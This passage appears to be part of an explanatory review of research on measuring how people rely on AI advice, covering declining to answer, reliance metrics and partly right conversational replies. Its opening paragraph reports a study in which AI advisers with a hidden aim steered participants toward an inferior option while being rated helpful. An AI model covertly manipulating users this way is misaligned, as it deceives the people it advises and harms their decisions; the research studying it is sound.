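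Researchers can judge whether influence is harmful if they build a better option into the task. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people rated four options, one of which was best under the scenario's conditions, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim to promote an inferior option, and these raised the odds of preferring it by roughly 5 to 8 times. Most participants still called them helpful. The judgment of harm depends on the researchers being right about which option is best, which is easier to accept when the inferior option is a product that doesn't exist than when the question is how to handle a fight with a friend.

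A questionnaire about people's values cannot serve as an answer key for their decisions, because the same value can motivate different actions, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) notes. The study used such a questionnaire to work out which side of eight everyday dilemmas each of 121 participants' values favoured. When participants chose which of three AI advisers to ask, they most often (40%) picked one that reasoned from their values but recommended against the side those values favoured. If following their values counted as the right answer, they would seem to prefer bad advice, but they may have wanted to hear a case they had not considered.

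Participants could also refuse all three advisers for new, hypothetical tasks. They did so in 12% of choices when the adviser would only advise them, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. A measure based only on responses to advice would leave out these refusals.

### When people can say "I don't know"

People can also decline to answer the question itself. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants saw six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers used the language model Step 3.5 Flash and chose questions it almost always got wrong.

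In one of the experiments, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI. Declining also fell, from 35% to 1%, when the advice appeared automatically without people asking for it. Across the conditions with no money at stake for which the researchers report accuracy, people got 27.5% of the questions right without AI and 9.2% with it.

Another of the experiments shows how the three outcomes changed. With money at stake, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

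| | Declined | Right | Wrong | Right when they answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, nothing at stake | 32% | 28% | 40% | 41% |
| AI, nothing at stake | 2% | 11% | 87% | 11% |
| No AI, money at stake | 41% | 27% | 32% | 46% |
| AI, money at stake | 8% | 16% | 76% | 17% |

With nothing at stake, access to the AI raised the share of wrong answers by 47 percentage points. Of these, 30 came from people declining less often and 17 from a fall in right answers. The AI therefore replaced some answers people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge.

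Money made people more careful, but it did not remove the effect. They consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and they declined slightly more often. The researchers had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no significant evidence of this in any of the three experiments that tested it.

The payments also provide a benchmark. Since a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, people should answer only if they have a better than even chance of being right. In general:

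Answer if the chance of being right > loss for a wrong answer ÷ (gain for a right answer + loss for a wrong answer)

People without AI lost an average of 0.5 cents per question, and people with AI lost 6 cents. Both groups would have done better by declining every time, so even the people without AI answered slightly too often.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that having an answer available lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. However, people may have kept the same threshold and become surer of the answer. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence with money at stake was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. Someone who believes they have a 73.5% chance of being right should answer under these payments, so their mistake is believing the AI. Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing how often people decline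 at the same level of confidence with and without AI.

The size of the fall also depends on how often people decline without AI, which varied with the experiment's design. In the experiment that asked for confidence ratings, people without AI declined only 17% of the time when nothing was at stake. The researchers suspect that the ratings encouraged guessing, and dropped the ratings from later experiments.

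### What switch fraction and RSR would miss

Marcoccia and colleagues did not collect first answers, so nobody can calculate switch fraction or RSR for their experiments. Even with first answers, both measures could miss the main result. Suppose a person first answers 100 questions without advice, getting 28 right and 40 wrong and saying "I don't know" to 32. The person then sees advice that is always wrong, either in a plain format or with a warning that makes them keep every "I don't know".

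| Final answers | Plain advice | Advice with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 11 | 11 |
| Wrong | 87 | 57 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 32 |

If all 11 right answers were also right at first, RSR is 11 ÷ 28, or 39%, in both formats. The warning prevents 30 wrong answers, but RSR stays the same because it covers only questions that the person first got right.

The switch fraction depends on whether "I don't know" counts as disagreeing with the AI. If it doesn't, the fraction leaves out these 32 questions and may also be the same for both formats. If it does, the fraction reflects the difference between the formats, but a person who had no answer counts the same as one who gave up a right answer.

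RSR has a further problem if people can decline to give a final answer. Someone who starts with the right answer, sees wrong advice and changes to "I don't know" lowers their RSR as much as someone who adopts the wrong advice. But a doctor who is unsure might order another test, while one who adopts the wrong advice might give the wrong treatment.

### What advice that is always wrong can show

When advice is good, people who stop saying "I don't know" may just be making sensible use of a reliable source. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation for the change they saw by using unreliable advice. People with access to it did worse than people without it.

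But participants could not have known how unreliable the AI was. They received no accuracy figure, and their experience with other AI systems may have led them to expect better advice. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people use its answer on 85 of 100 questions, they get about 77 right from those alone, far more than the 28 or so they would get by answering all 100 themselves. The same strategy fails badly if the AI is always wrong. The experiments therefore show over-reliance in the sense that people followed wrong advice, but they don't show that the strategy was a bad one given what people knew.

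Experiments with no right advice also cannot show whether people tell good advice from bad, because RAIR has no cases to count and d′ has no hit rate. A person who accepts everything looks the same as one who accepts most wrong advice but would accept right advice even more often.

A drop in "I don't know" answers isn't always a bad sign, because if the AI were usually right, most of the additional answers would be right too. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people decline as rarely when the AI is usually right. This matters for current systems because GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed the hardest film question but often got the others right.

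### Conversations with partly right replies

Reliance is harder to measure in conversations with a language model because they often contain no single recommendation. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a user may accept a model's argument but reject its conclusion, or the reverse. A reply can also mix right and wrong claims, and its influence can build up over many turns as the user rephrases questions and adopts the model's framing of the problem.

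One of their proposals is to measure how much of the model's output ends up in the user's work. Normalised edit distance, for example, is the number of changes needed to turn one text into another, divided by the length of the text. Semantic similarity compares the meaning of sentences or paragraphs instead of their wording. Both capture partial adoption, but neither shows whether the user kept the right parts. Changing "50 mg" to "5 mg" in a 600-character reply alters less than 0.2% of it, although this may be the only correction that matters.

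Ibrahim and colleagues also propose measuring which parts of a reply people accept. For example, a reply might contain ten claims of equal length, eight right and two wrong.

| What the user does | Wording kept | Right claims kept | Wrong claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the reply | 100% | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Rewrites every sentence but keeps every claim | Almost none | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 |
| Deletes the two wrong claims | 80% | 8 of 8 | 0 of 2 |

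Judged by wording, the second user seems to rely on the model least, yet they repeat both of its mistakes. Counting the claims they share with the model reveals this, but the user may have known some of those claims already. Other measures that don't record the user's answer before they see the model's have the same weakness. Treating all claims as equally important can also mislead, because one wrong assumption at the start of an analysis can invalidate everything after it.

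Researchers can account for prior knowledge by planting errors, which Ibrahim and colleagues suggest for controlled studies, and randomly assigning which users see them. Suppose half of the users see a reply with the right date for an event and half see the same reply with a wrong date. If the wrong date appears in 60% of the texts from users who saw it and 5% of the texts from the others, seeing the error made users 55 percentage points more likely to repeat it. Unlike the coin flips in the farming study, this method identifies harmful influence, but it works only for claims that researchers can check.

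Researchers can also record whether users verify claims, for instance by opening the sources. Ibrahim and colleagues say that heavy reliance with little checking may be a sign of over-reliance even when the usual measures look good. However, a user who checks little may already know enough to recognise that a claim is right.

For questions without a right answer, such as which career to choose, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by what happens to the user. They define over-reliance as relying on the model and not achieving the desired outcome. Under-reliance means not relying on it and not achieving the outcome, when only relying on it would have worked. Only the definition of under-reliance considers what would have happened otherwise. By their definition, someone who follows excellent advice on a job application and still gets rejected has over-relied, even if they would also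 have been rejected without the advice. A fairer definition of over-reliance would require that the person would have done better without the model. To estimate how often this happens, researchers would need to randomly assign some people to work without the model, and they might have to wait weeks for the results.

Judging the finished work is quicker. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports a study in which 20 professionals thought aloud while doing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, but they finished less. The participants chose how much to delegate, so their skill may explain part of the difference. Still, counting completed tasks would have favoured the people who delegated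 most.
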